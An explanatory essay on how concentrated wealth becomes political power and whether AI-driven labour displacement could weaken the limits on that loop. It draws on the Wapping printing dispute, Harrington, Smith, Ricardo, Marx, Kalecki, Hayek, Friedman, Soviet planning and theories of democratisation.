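# Economic and political concentration: how wealth becomes power, and what changes if AI displaces labour

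## The argument and the terms it uses

Economic concentration means that few people or firms hold a large share of income, wealth, sales or control over production. Political concentration means that few people can decide public policy without effective checks by others, even if the constitution provides for them. People who control much of an economy tend to gain control over its politics. Two things have limited this tendency: the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among many people, and owners and rulers have needed many people's work to produce goods, raise taxes and field armies. Since about 2022, a number of researchers have argued that artificial intelligence weakens both limits. They describe a loop in which machines take over paid work, the owners of the machines grow richer, and the owners' political power grows with their wealth.

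### A newspaper and its printers

During the British miners' strike of 1984–85, printers at the *Sun*, Rupert Murdoch's tabloid, refused to handle a front page that showed the miners' leader, Arthur Scargill, apparently giving a Nazi salute. The paper appeared without the picture or headline but with a notice explaining why, which Flashbak's *The Sun At 40* reproduces. Printers who backed the miners also kept the *Sun* off the streets for three days, according to Press Gazette. Blissett's *Fatally Divided?* explains that the printers' unions had also decided, for over half a century, who filled vacancies outside journalism, how many production staff worked a shift and which workers did which tasks.

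Murdoch then equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, where journalists could enter their text directly, without compositors to set the type. About 6,000 workers went on strike in January 1986, but the papers still came out. NZPA-AP's *Picketers jeer as another Murdoch paper comes out*, a news agency report from the first days of the strike, said about 100 people were printing the *Sun* and *The Times*, all members of the electricians' union. The company dismissed all the strikers, and the unions gave up after a year.

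After the move, a printer could still refuse to print a picture or work a shift, but the owner could now publish the newspaper anyway. Murdoch still needed journalists to write, electricians to run the presses and drivers to deliver the papers, and any of these groups could in principle have stopped him. But he needed fewer people than before, and enough of them were willing to work. Once an owner has a machine for a group's task, what can those workers still refuse to do, and who loses if they refuse?

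The unions lost the dispute for reasons besides the new machines. They took secondary action (action against firms other than the employer in the dispute), which had recently become unlawful, and the High Court seized their assets when they would not stop. Many scholars think that new technology and a hostile political climate together made the strike unwinnable. Others blame divisions within and between the unions, and Blissett adds personal enmity among their leaders. People also disagreed about whether the printers' veto was a healthy check. The Socialist Party, in *1986 Wapping strike*, calls the ability to stop the presses "a form of workers' oversight", while NZPA-AP describes unions that had preserved antiquated methods for decades. A small organised group that decides what a newspaper may print also has concentrated power. The printers' veto matters for the larger argument because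 the owner could not ignore it.

### The terms

Labour displacement happens when machines take over tasks that people did for pay, whether or not unemployment follows. The compositors were displaced in this sense, including any who found another job within a week.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of assets. Wages can rise while the labour share falls. If national income grows from 100 to 150 while total pay grows from 60 to 75, workers earn a quarter more, but the labour share drops from 60 to 50 per cent. The argument about power depends on the share as well as the wage, because how well people can compete for influence depends on how much they have relative to others.

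Rents are income above what it takes to keep an asset in its present use or a person in their present job. Monopoly profit and oil revenue are the usual examples, but workers can earn rents too. The print unions won comparatively high pay through their control of hiring, and some of that pay was probably rent. Such rents are one reason employers have an incentive to automate where workers are strongest.

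Labour leverage is the influence people have because production, taxation or armed force needs their work and cooperation. It includes bargaining over wages, but also the influence of soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd and of taxpayers whose earnings fund the state.

Formal power is power that the law grants, such as a vote or a seat in parliament. Actual power comes from money, organisation or force. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, call these de jure and de facto power, and they trace de facto power to two sources. One is a group's ability to act together, as when medieval peasants revolted despite having no constitutional rights. The other is its economic resources, which it can spend on turning existing institutions to its advantage or on hiring force. They build their theory on resources alone, because they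 know of no satisfactory theory of when groups manage to act together. Labour leverage depends largely on acting together, but it also requires an employer who needs the workers. In 1986 the printers could still organise a strike of thousands, but the owner no longer needed them.

### The loop in four links

Wealth and power can reinforce each other without AI. In Acemoglu and colleagues' account, a society's political institutions determine who holds formal power, and its distribution of resources largely determines who holds actual power. The group with more power overall chooses the economic rules, such as who may own what and how securely, and influences future political institutions. Because the economic rules shape the later distribution of resources, a rich group can secure rules that keep it rich. Shocks, including new technologies, can disrupt this cycle by shifting actual power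 to another group.

The argument about AI puts labour displacement into this loop at two points. It has four links:

1. Displacement moves income from wages to owners (the income link).
2. Owners use their wealth to gain political influence (the influence link).
3. Displacement reduces labour leverage (the leverage link).
4. Owners use their influence to shape tax, labour, competition and AI rules in ways that favour further displacement or protect existing wealth (the rules link).

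The income link gives owners more to spend on politics, and the leverage link leaves other people with less power to oppose them. Both effects shape the rules link, which feeds back into displacement. Lobbying and campaign spending are the familiar ways to turn wealth into influence, but *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that a firm also has influence over public debate, even before it spends anything on politics, if its AI systems control what people find when they search or how the news is summarised for them.

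Bell and Korinek (2024) describe a similar loop in *AI's economic peril to democracy*. In their account, high inequality weakens democracy through elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent. A weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality through progressive policies. They fear that a shock such as large-scale labour displacement could speed this up and leave society in a new equilibrium, with much larger income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens.

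Even if all four links hold, whether concentration levels off or keeps growing depends on how strong they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra 1 per cent of national wealth in the hands of the richest owners leads, after one full turn of the loop, to a further 0.5 per cent. The next turn adds 0.25, the one after that 0.125, and the total approaches 2 per cent. If each turn instead added 1.2 times as much as the one before, concentration would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it.

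### The two limits

Dispersed knowledge is knowledge of local circumstances that many separate people hold and cannot easily pass to a central decision-maker. People have long used it to argue against central planning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a café chain. The manager of one café knows the neighbourhood's tastes and headquarters does not, so it makes sense to leave the manager with decision rights, meaning the authority to decide how to use an asset when no contract settles the matter. Dispersed knowledge restrains the income link because an owner who cannot extract what the manager knows has to keep the manager, pay for the knowledge and accept some independence. It also restrains economic concentration directly, because one head office can run only so many cafés well.

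Dependence on labour limits the leverage link. While production, taxation and armed force as a whole still need many people, workers displaced from one trade lose leverage, but workers in other trades keep theirs and can use it on the displaced workers' behalf. This dependence also limits the rules link, because rules become hard to enforce when enough workers detest them.

Neither limit does much to restrain the influence link. An owner can employ thousands of people, rely on their knowledge every day, and still outspend them in politics. Other arrangements restrain that link, such as competitive elections, courts, a free press and limits on political money. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that whether centralised economic control becomes a political problem will depend less on the centralisation than on how societies hold power to account. This leaves open whether institutions of accountability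 can last if labour leverage no longer supports them, and people who fear the loop mostly doubt that they can.

### Three claims that need separating

Writers on AI and power often fail to distinguish the claims that a few firms gain relative to other firms, that owners gain relative to workers, and that rulers gain relative to citizens. Each can be true while the others are false.

If a software company wins its rivals' customers and hires their staff at the same pay, its market becomes more concentrated, but the division of income between owners and workers doesn't change. If every publisher in a city installs the same typesetting system in the same year, the owners all gain relative to their compositors, but not relative to each other. Neither change makes a government harder to remove, and voters could still choose to tax the gains and share them out.

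Rulers can also gain at the expense of private owners. Acemoglu and colleagues describe medieval monarchs who seized producers' property, taxed arbitrarily and reneged on their debts. Keeping much of the economy's resources strengthened these monarchs' hold on power. A modern government that used AI to supervise every firm in the country would fit the same pattern, and the richest owners might be among the first to lose.

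The income link leads to economic concentration only where ownership is narrow. If pension funds or a public fund held most of the machines on behalf of the whole population, income could shift from wages to returns on ownership and still go to the same people.

### What would count against each link

The income link would look weak if machines took over many tasks across an economy and the labour share held steady or rose because displaced people moved into new work that paid as much, or if competition passed most of the savings on to customers through lower prices. Evidence from a single trade is not enough to judge the link. Hsu (2026) reports in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that electricians and pipe fitters in the United States are getting a great deal of work from data centre construction, but their gain would matter little here unless it showed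 up in the national total.

The influence link can be tested only where rich and other citizens want different things, because when everyone wants the same policy, the outcome doesn't show who influenced it. If other citizens got their way about as often as the rich did, the link would fail. A correlation between wealth and influence would not be enough to establish the link, since politically connected people may have become rich through their connections.

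Workers who kept winning concessions after machines could do much of their work would be evidence against the leverage link. Some workers are organising, including at AI companies. About 14,000 security officers who guard the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology firms authorised a strike in September 2026, according to *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) in The News International, a Pakistani daily. British staff of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, voted in May to unionise to oppose military uses of the company's AI, as Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*. These votes show that workers are willing to act together, but they would count against the link only if the companies changed course. Hsu finds that a union of American nurses has brought some hospitals to negotiate over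 AI systems but has so far been unable to keep the systems out.

A dispute at Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx, shows how hard a single case can be to interpret. Its nurses struck for 41 days early in 2026. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that when they returned, the nurses who reviewed patients' files for insurance purposes had to use a new software tool. In May, twelve of these nurses received notice that their positions would be eliminated. In the Bronx Times' *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that's not good for patients*, one of the twelve says that two doctors and AI software replaced them, although the union had bargained for contract language to prevent this. The hospital calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading", according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI, nurses' union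 says* (2026). If the union is right, a long strike and a contract did not protect a task that the employer could automate. Even then, the loss of twelve file-review jobs is weak evidence about the leverage of bedside nurses, whom the hospital plainly still needs.

The rules link would fail if governments regularly taxed capital more heavily, broke up dominant firms or restricted automation against the wishes of the richest owners. It would weaken if owners wanted opposite rules and their spending cancelled out. Small steps are only weak evidence against it. For example, some American states and cities now make companies disclose the use of AI in hiring or layoff decisions, but this costs a large firm almost nothing. A rule that suits owners also does not prove that they obtained it. Hsu reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has called on its 900,000 members to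 ask their elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centres. If such moratoriums fail, AI companies will have the outcome they want, but part of the pressure for it will have come from organised labour.

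## 1656 to 1962: property, labour and knowledge as sources of power

### Land and the army's food

The idea that government depends on who owns property predates industrialisation. James Harrington, an English gentleman who had attended Charles I in captivity before the king's execution in 1649, set out his version in *The Commonwealth of Oceana*, published in 1656 under Oliver Cromwell. He argued that the monarchy fell because land ownership had changed. The law had allowed nobles to sell their estates, and the throne lost the support those estates had given it.

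Harrington set rough thresholds of land ownership for each form of government. If one man owns all the land in a territory, or about three quarters of it, the government is an absolute monarchy, as in Ottoman Turkey. If a nobility, alone or with the clergy, holds a similar share, it is a mixed monarchy, in which the king has to keep his agreements with the nobles. If land is spread so widely that neither one man nor a few own more than everyone else, it is a commonwealth. A ruler can impose a form of government that doesn't fit the distribution of land, but Harrington expected it to be short-lived. He thought an even split was worse. If nobles and people each held about half the land, neither could settle who governed, and one would eventually consume the other, as he believed the people had done in Athens and the nobles in Rome.

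Harrington argued that land gave its owner military power because it fed soldiers. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that agreements are only words without a sword to enforce them. Harrington replied that someone must hold the sword, and that an army "is a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed". A king who owns the land can feed his soldiers and ignore his promises. If the nobles own it, the soldiers are their tenants and retainers, and a king who breaks his word may have to fight them.

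In this argument, power comes from other people's need for bread. It leaves out the owner's need for people to work his fields and garrison his castle. That need gives labour its leverage, and later writers had to add it.

Harrington also saw that government could in turn shape the distribution of property. He wanted an agrarian law to keep the balance of landholding fixed and so protect the commonwealth built on it. He worried less about fortunes in money, which he thought had no firm roots, except in trading states with little land, such as Holland and Genoa. Most wealth in a modern economy is not farmland, so his exception now usually applies.

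The monarchy returned in 1660, although the Crown had not regained the land it would have needed under Harrington's theory. This counts against any version of the theory in which property determines the form of government within a few years. A defender could point to 1688–89, when a Parliament of landowners replaced one king and set conditions for the next, but a theory that allows such long delays is hard to refute.

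### Masters, workmen and Parliament

Adam Smith doubted that wealth turned directly into political power. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he repeated Hobbes's remark that wealth is power, but added that a man who inherits a great fortune does not necessarily inherit civil or military authority with it. The fortune immediately gives him the ability to buy other people's labour and its products. Smith did, however, describe how employers got their way in bargaining and in Parliament.

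In a dispute over wages, employers had three advantages. They were few, so they could combine more easily. The law prohibited workers' combinations but not employers'. Employers could also hold out longer, because a landlord or manufacturer could live for a year or two on what he had already accumulated, while many workmen could not last a week without employment and hardly any could last a year. Smith granted that in the long run the workman might be as necessary to his master as the master to him, "but the necessity is not so immediate". Labour leverage therefore depends on savings as well as on how much the employer needs the work. Two groups of workers with identical skills will have different leverage if only one has a strike fund.

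Smith thought that employers always had a tacit agreement to hold wages down, but that they broke it and bid against each other when workers became scarce. This happened where demand for labour grew every year. Common labourers in New York earned about two shillings sterling a day, more than those in London, although England was much richer than New York. Smith concluded that wages depended on the growth of wealth rather than its amount. He also assumed that when a country's revenue and capital grew, its demand for workers necessarily grew too.

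Smith's account of Parliament is harsher. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on how “furious monopolists” will fight to the bitter end* reproduces a passage in which he compares manufacturers protected from competition to "an overgrown standing army" that intimidates the legislature. He says members who supported their monopoly gained a reputation for understanding trade, while those who obstructed it faced abuse and sometimes physical danger, whatever their rank or record. Smith thought free trade in Britain was as unlikely as the founding of an Oceana.

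The manufacturers in this passage stirred up their workmen against reformers. Their large workforce gave them more political power, because workers and owners both gained from the monopoly. Something similar happens when an electricians' union campaigns against limits on data centres. An owner's dependence on labour restrains him only where the workers want something different from what he wants.

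Organisation was also a source of power. Smith observed that town merchants and manufacturers combined readily, while landlords, farmers and country labourers seldom did. He also observed that trade rules favoured the towns by raising the prices country people paid, and that merchants often persuaded country people that this served the general interest.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Smith's assumption that more capital means more demand for workers lasted until David Ricardo, a London financier turned economist, examined it. He had supported the usual view of machinery. In that view, if a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings and people buy only twice as many, some stocking makers lose their jobs. But the capital that paid them still exists, and its owner will use it to hire people for something else, so wages hold up and stockings get cheaper.

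Ricardo withdrew this opinion in a chapter he added to the 1821 edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that he had mistakenly supposed that whenever a society's net income rose, its gross income rose too. He used "net income" to mean what landlords and capitalists receive, while gross income also includes what supports the workers.

In his example, a capitalist uses £20,000 to farm and make necessities. Buildings and implements account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays wages for the year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 profit. The next year he has half the workers build a machine while the other half carry on with ordinary production. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He consumes £2,000 of the goods as usual, so £5,500 is left for wages.

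| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and implements | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | £7,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Yearly output | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist is as rich as before and makes the same profit, so he has no reason to mind that output has halved. But he can now employ less than half as much labour. Ricardo concluded that workers who thought machinery often harmed them were reasoning from correct economics rather than from prejudice and error.

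He added several qualifications. Inventions usually arrive gradually and draw on new savings rather than capital already in use. Cheaper goods also let owners save more from the same profit, and they can use the extra savings to hire people again. If output rises enough, everyone gains. He still expected demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital, because rising wages make machines more attractive.

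The £20,000 example also assumes that employers can pay workers only from a stock set aside beforehand, a theory of wages that economists largely abandoned later in the nineteenth century. His second example depends less on this theory. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them would keep horses that bring him a greater return, so he replaces those men with horses. Total output and the farmer's income can both grow while demand for labour falls. The displaced men find work only if the farmer spends his extra income in ways that employ them, for instance by buying manufactured goods or hiring servants.

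Workers' income depends partly on what owners buy. Ricardo noted that a rich man who keeps many servants employs far more people than one who spends the same sum on furniture. He also noted that a government at war needs more men as soldiers and sailors. When the war ends, those men compete for other jobs and push wages down.

He did not want the state to discourage machines, because owners would then take their capital abroad and it would employ no one at home. Owners who can move their capital abroad therefore have influence over legislators without having to bribe or threaten them.

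### What the factory does to workers

Karl Marx praised Ricardo for seeing that machinery produces redundant workers as well as goods. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he treated these workers as a permanent part of capitalism and called them the industrial reserve army. He argued that as firms grow, they spend a rising share of their capital on machines. Workers lose their jobs and compete for those that remain, and those still employed accept lower pay and harder work because the unemployed could replace them. When a boom reduces unemployment and wages rise, employers have more reason to mechanise, which puts people out of work again.

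But Marx thought the factory also strengthened workers. It put hundreds of people in one building, under the same rules and with the same grievances, and trained them to work together. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Friedrich Engels argued that industry brought workers together in larger numbers and that railways helped them join their local struggles into a national one.

Marx's contrasting case was the French peasantry. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), he described millions of smallholders who lived in the same way but worked separately, with little contact or organisation between them. He argued that they could not act for themselves as a class and so looked to Louis Bonaparte, who had ended the republic in a coup in December 1851. This fits poorly with Harrington's theory, which would predict a commonwealth in a country with so many small proprietors.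 The peasants' land gave each family some independence but did not help them act together.

So the factory made each worker easier to replace but also made it easier for workers to strike together. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how the machine works. In the 1830s British manufacturers promoted the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that took over much of the skilled spinner's work, as a remedy for strikes, and Marx cited it as a weapon against labour. But someone still had to mind the mule, deal with faults and supervise the assistants, and the men who did this later built one of the strongest unions in the cotton industry. At Wapping, by contrast, the owner no longer needed the compositors and had enough willing people to run the presses from the first days of the strike.

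Marx expected organised workers to win in the end because he expected industry to keep gathering them in larger numbers. His prediction of revolution in the most industrial countries failed. His reasoning about workers' leverage doesn't depend on that prediction, but it does require workplaces with many workers. If production needs few people, the unemployed still weaken the bargaining position of those who have jobs, and fewer workers meet on the shop floor.

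### Why an employer might prefer unemployment

Marx suggested that employers benefit from a "reserve army" of unemployed workers. Michał Kalecki, a Polish economist working in England, asked in 1943 whether employers would defend unemployment even when it cost them money. By then economists understood that a government could keep nearly everyone in work by spending enough. Firms would sell more and earn higher profits than in ordinary times. Kalecki thought that even if workers used their position to win better wages, employers would mostly pass the cost on in prices, at the expense of people on fixed incomes.

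Employers might still object. Without such spending, employment depends on business confidence, so a government that alarms investors risks a slump. This gives owners an indirect veto over policy, which they would lose if the state could create jobs itself. They might also dislike what the money was spent on, especially if public investment competed with private firms or subsidies made people less dependent on wages. And they would lose a means of discipline. *Rediscovering Kalecki*, in The Political Quarterly, describes his point that dismissal would matter little to workers who could easily find another job.

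Kalecki thought that business leaders cared more about factory discipline and political stability than about profit. He thought fascist governments could offer both full employment and discipline because they suppressed workers by force. In a democracy, according to *The Political Quarterly*, he expected business to favour limited intervention, such as measures to encourage private investment. Toporowski (2023), in *Political Aspects of Full Employment in Retrospect*, argues that Kalecki saw full employment as a transition to socialism. If owners saw it that way too, they would have resisted full employment to defend ownership itself, which is easier to understand as a motive than a desire to control workers.

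Several Western countries came close to full employment for two decades after the Second World War, and business did not prevent it, which is strong evidence against the claim that owners always can. Sawyer (2023), in *Political Aspects of Full Employment*, describes Kalecki's argument as being about resistance to *prolonged* full employment, which allows for a delayed reaction. Unemployment did rise in the 1970s and 1980s, when many governments turned to fighting inflation. But oil prices and inflation could also explain the rise, and the timing alone does not prove that employers wanted to discipline workers.

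If Kalecki was right about motives, the leverage link can operate largely without the income link. An employer who values control might install a machine to avoid negotiating with workers, even if it saves no money. Standard accounts of automation, in which firms choose the cheaper method, would not explain this choice.

### Could a planner do without owners?

Marx's followers proposed to end the power of private owners by putting production under public control. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that this could not work efficiently, which started the socialist calculation debate. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig summarise him, without private ownership of the means of production there is no real market for capital goods, and so no genuine prices for them. A planner deciding whether to build a railway or a dam then has no common measure of what the steel and labour for each would be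 worth in other uses.

Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices. In Lange's version, the board announces a price for each good, and state managers treat it as given and choose the cheapest way to produce. The board raises the price if there is a shortage and lowers it if unsold stock piles up. It would find workable prices by trial and error, much as a market does, and society would own the capital.

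Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, moved the dispute from prices to knowledge. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist then in London, agreed that if one mind had all the relevant facts about resources and wants, the best plan would follow by logic. His objection was that no mind ever has them. The argument runs in six steps:

1. The facts needed to run an economy exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces, each held by a different person.
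2. Many of these facts are not scientific. They concern particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle, a surplus stock or a cargo ship about to sail half empty.
3. Such circumstances change all the time, so no one can draw up a plan once and leave the rest to routine.
4. A central office must rely on statistics, and statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality. Those differences may be exactly what a decision depends on.
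5. The person on the spot must therefore make the decision.
6. That person also needs to know how the decision fits in with everyone else's, and prices provide enough of this information.

Hayek illustrates the last step with tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Users economise and turn to substitutes, then to substitutes for the substitutes. They can do this without knowing why tin has become scarce, and hardly any of them do know. Hayek thought the adjustment was never perfect and worked less well when prices were rigid.

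The third step is hard to dispute, because people's circumstances will keep changing. The fourth is less secure, because it describes the methods of a 1940s statistical office. If sensors and records captured the half-empty ship, headquarters might know about it as soon as the shipper did. Headquarters would still lack the knowledge that people cannot put into words or do not want to reveal. The sixth step is incomplete, because prices carry information only about what people pay for. If a factory pollutes a river, prices do not reflect the harm to people downstream unless a law or a court makes the factory pay for it.

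Smith had partly anticipated this idea. The University of Glasgow's *The Politics of Wealth* quotes his remark that "no human wisdom or knowledge could ever be sufficient" for overseeing private people's industry. Hayek later explained why wiser officials would not help.

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, identified a separate limit in 1955. He argued that people cannot compare every option and its consequences, so they look for one that is good enough. A chief executive could therefore receive a full report from every shop and still be unable to use it. Better communication would not solve this problem and might make it worse by giving the executive more to read.

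Neither limit shows that an economy needs private owners. Simon's is a reason to delegate, which armies and state ministries can also do. Hayek's shows that local people must take many decisions, but a large company can give its branch managers wide discretion while the owners keep the profits. By 1945 some companies employed hundreds of thousands of people, so a lot of planning under one owner was possible. Hayek doesn't say at what size the loss of knowledge becomes too costly.

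### From useful knowledge to bargaining power

Hayek's essay compares the efficiency of economic systems. An argument about power also has to establish how much people with local knowledge can demand for it. Brynjolfsson and Benzell work this out with a small model in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2018).

A wholesaler improves a product and a retailer studies local customers, and sales depend on the efforts of both. Because each controls something essential, they split the revenue equally. Each therefore receives only half of what extra effort earns, so both hold back. After deducting effort, each gains 3 units, for a total of 6. If the wholesaler acquires the retailer's knowledge of demand, it can set the efficient amount of work and pay the retailer just enough to cover her effort. The total gain rises to 8, and the wholesaler takes all of it.

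The retailer's revenue is the same in both cases, but when she loses her private knowledge, she works twice as hard for it and has nothing left over. The loss takes away all her bargaining power but makes the economy more productive, so someone who measured only output would see an improvement. The model assumes that she cannot find better work elsewhere. If several wholesalers competed for her labour, she could keep part of the gain even without her private knowledge.

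This logic only partly applies to rulers. A wholesaler who ignores what retailers know will lose sales to another firm, whereas a government that ignores what its people know becomes poorer but may stay in office if it has imprisoned its rivals. Whether dispersed knowledge limits political power therefore depends on how much the ruler needs an efficient economy, for example to keep up with a foreign enemy.

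### Do private markets separate the two kinds of power?

Hayek had already argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that whoever controls all production controls the means to every other end, including where people live and what they can read. When many people own property independently, he wrote, none of them has complete power over anyone. He thought a millionaire employer had far less power over him than a minor official backed by the force of the state.

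The American economist Milton Friedman developed this idea in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He argued that competitive markets separate economic from political power, so that one can offset the other. If the state is the only employer, critics of the government depend on it for their living and need its permission to print a leaflet. If businesses are privately owned, critics need only find one owner willing to employ or finance them. One of his examples was the Hollywood writers whom the studios had blacklisted as suspected communists. Some kept selling scripts under false names, because producers wanted good scripts more than they wanted to punish the writers. He also pointed out that a rich patron could fund a radical cause, as Engels had supported Marx.

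Marx would have replied that a worker may choose among employers but still needs one, and that employers as a class have common interests which the state serves. Kalecki's account of business confidence makes this reply more precise. Thousands of owners can each postpone investment when they dislike a government's plans. Together they may cause a slump that brings the government down, even though they have never met and none of them intends that result. Competition among them does not protect the government, since they are all reacting to the same policy.

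The two sides are mostly describing different dangers. Friedman's mechanism protects a dissident from one hostile employer, or from an official who wants to deprive her of a living. It does not protect a political programme that nearly all owners oppose. Some of Friedman's admirers also claimed more than he did. He held that capitalism was necessary for political freedom but not sufficient, and he listed fascist Italy and Spain among the countries that had private enterprise without freedom. Twentieth-century history fits the claim about necessity fairly well, as no state that abolished most private production kept competitive elections for long. But many of those states' governments had taken power by force, so their economic system may not have caused the lack of freedom.

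Smith's account raises a different problem for Friedman's argument, because the manufacturers who intimidated Parliament were private owners in a market economy who used their wealth to obtain protection from competition. Friedman's answer was to keep government small, so that it had few favours to sell. That would weaken the rules link if it lasted, but the owners who benefit from such favours would have good reason to oppose it. Later research on political influence examines how often business wins such contests.

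The protection Friedman describes also depends on demand for labour. The blacklisted writers survived because employers could gain from hiring them. A dissident whose work no employer wants has to rely on savings, charity or a patron's goodwill.

### The Soviet computers

The Soviet Union had the strongest reason to find out whether machines could overcome Hayek's objection, and it also had the mathematics. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, devised a method, later known as linear programming, for calculating the best use of limited resources. It also produced a value for each scarce resource, showing how much more the plan could achieve with one extra unit. Planners could use these values for some of the purposes prices serve, which weakens Mises's claim that calculation was impossible without a market.

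Official interest grew with the arrival of computers. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, proposed that the army's machines should also serve the civilian economy. He lost his post and his party membership. From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kiev, designed OGAS, a national network to connect enterprises to regional centres and to Moscow. In 1970 the leadership declined to fund it in full. The Finance Ministry and the Central Statistical Administration had fought over the project, and individual ministries built their own systems, many of which could not exchange data.

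The full network therefore never ran, and its failure is not evidence of whether it would have worked. Most evidence about planning has to come from the system the computers were meant to improve. It helps to ask whether each of that system's failures would still have happened if everyone had told the truth, and whether it would still have happened if the centre had known everything.

Some failures would have happened even if everyone had been completely honest. Planners worked with thousands of broad categories, while the economy produced millions of different items. They couldn't learn from an accurate figure for tonnes of steel pipe that a particular building site needed a different diameter the following week. A faster computer using the same totals would have made the plan more consistent, but the plan would still have been for the wrong pipes. The Soviet experience therefore supports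 the fourth step of Hayek's argument.

Other failures would have happened even with complete knowledge. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted their output in tonnes. Khrushchev, who headed the government, knew about the problem, and so did the people who made the chandeliers. It arose because managers were responding sensibly to a bad target, not because anyone lacked information.

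Many planning failures were problems of both information and incentives. A manager who produced more than the plan required could expect a higher target the next year, so it was safer to hide spare capacity and hoard materials. Managers could do this because the centre knew too little about what they had. Computers could have helped only if they had collected information without the managers' cooperation, or if the state had stopped punishing managers for good results. The ministries that obstructed Glushkov's network behaved much like these managers, since sharing data would have meant giving up some control.

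Soviet managers and officials could use their knowledge to bargain over targets and supplies, but ordinary citizens gained very little power this way. People who knew where the spare steel was could protect their factories, but they could not vote out the Politburo. The Communist Party kept its monopoly on government until 1990, which greatly reduced output.

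## 1959 to 2019: why elites came to share power

Ruling groups sometimes give up their monopoly on government. In much of western Europe, small elites had given the vote to most adult men by about 1920. From the late 1950s, sociologists, political scientists and economists tried to explain why elites had agreed to share power.

### Rich countries, landlords and factory workers

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset (1959) found that wealth and democracy were correlated. Among European and English-speaking countries, income averaged $695 a head in the stable democracies and $308 in the rest. The stable democracies were also more industrial, more urban and better educated. Lipset thought that wealth softened class conflict. Workers who were doing reasonably well could settle for gradual reform, and the rich had less to fear from losing an election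 if a little redistribution would not ruin them. But he thought rapid development could be destabilising, and he blamed extremism more on that upheaval than on poverty itself.

A comparison of countries at one moment cannot show whether wealth creates democracy or only helps it survive. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued in 1997 that wealth mainly helps democracy survive. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) report in *Only a Moment in Time?* that the pair put the risk of a democracy collapsing at practically zero once income passed $4,000 a head in 1990 dollars. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes objected in 2003 that data starting in 1950 left out the period when many rich countries became democratic. When they added the earlier years, income had a much larger effect on whether dictatorships democratised. But even a firm correlation would not explain why a ruling group yields power.

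Barrington Moore, another American sociologist, looked for the explanation in how landlords got their labour. In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) he contrasted England, where landlords turned to wool and wage labour and pushed many peasants off the land, with Prussia, where they grew grain with serfs. The Prussian landlords needed a state that would force peasants to stay, so they supported a strong monarchy. English landlords had less need for such a state and more in common with merchants. Moore thought democracy depended on the merchants and manufacturers of the towns, and wrote "no bourgeois, no democracy". He thought fascism could follow where this class was weak and landlords kept control, as in Germany and Japan, and communism where peasants rose against a failing old regime, as in Russia and China.

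Workers gain leverage from being needed only if they can leave or refuse. Moore's Prussian landlords depended heavily on peasants' work, so they wanted the power to coerce them. Albertus, in *Landowners and Democracy*, lists further reasons why large landowners tend to oppose democracy: they cannot easily shield their land from taxation, and a secret ballot makes it harder to tell their workers how to vote.

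Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens disagreed with Moore about the bourgeoisie. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992) they compared Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean and concluded that manufacturers and merchants often wanted a parliament for themselves but opposed giving their employees the vote. The organised working class pressed for full democracy most consistently, although it seldom won without allies among the middle classes or small farmers. On this view, industry promotes democracy because it brings workers together and weakens landlords. Lipset's correlation would then hold only while countries grow rich in ways that need many workers, which is one reason researchers later became interested in oil states.

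### When does a revolt pay?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled popular pressure formally. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they ask why an elite would extend the vote to people who will probably use it to tax the elite, and answer that the alternative was revolution. Their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, contains a simple version of the condition under which people revolt.

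The elite receives a share θ of national income, and everyone else receives 1 − θ. A revolt gives everyone else all that the elite owns but permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, leaving them 1 − μ to divide. They gain from revolt if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, that is, if θ is larger than μ.

Suppose total income is 100 and the elite's share, θ, is 0.5, so everyone else shares the other 50. If a revolt destroys 30 per cent of the economy, the others end up sharing 70, and revolt pays. If it destroys 60 per cent, they share only 40 and are better off not revolting. In this model, people therefore do not revolt in a very equal society. If μ, the fraction of the economy that a revolt destroys, is 0.3, revolt does not pay when the elite takes less than 30 of the 100.

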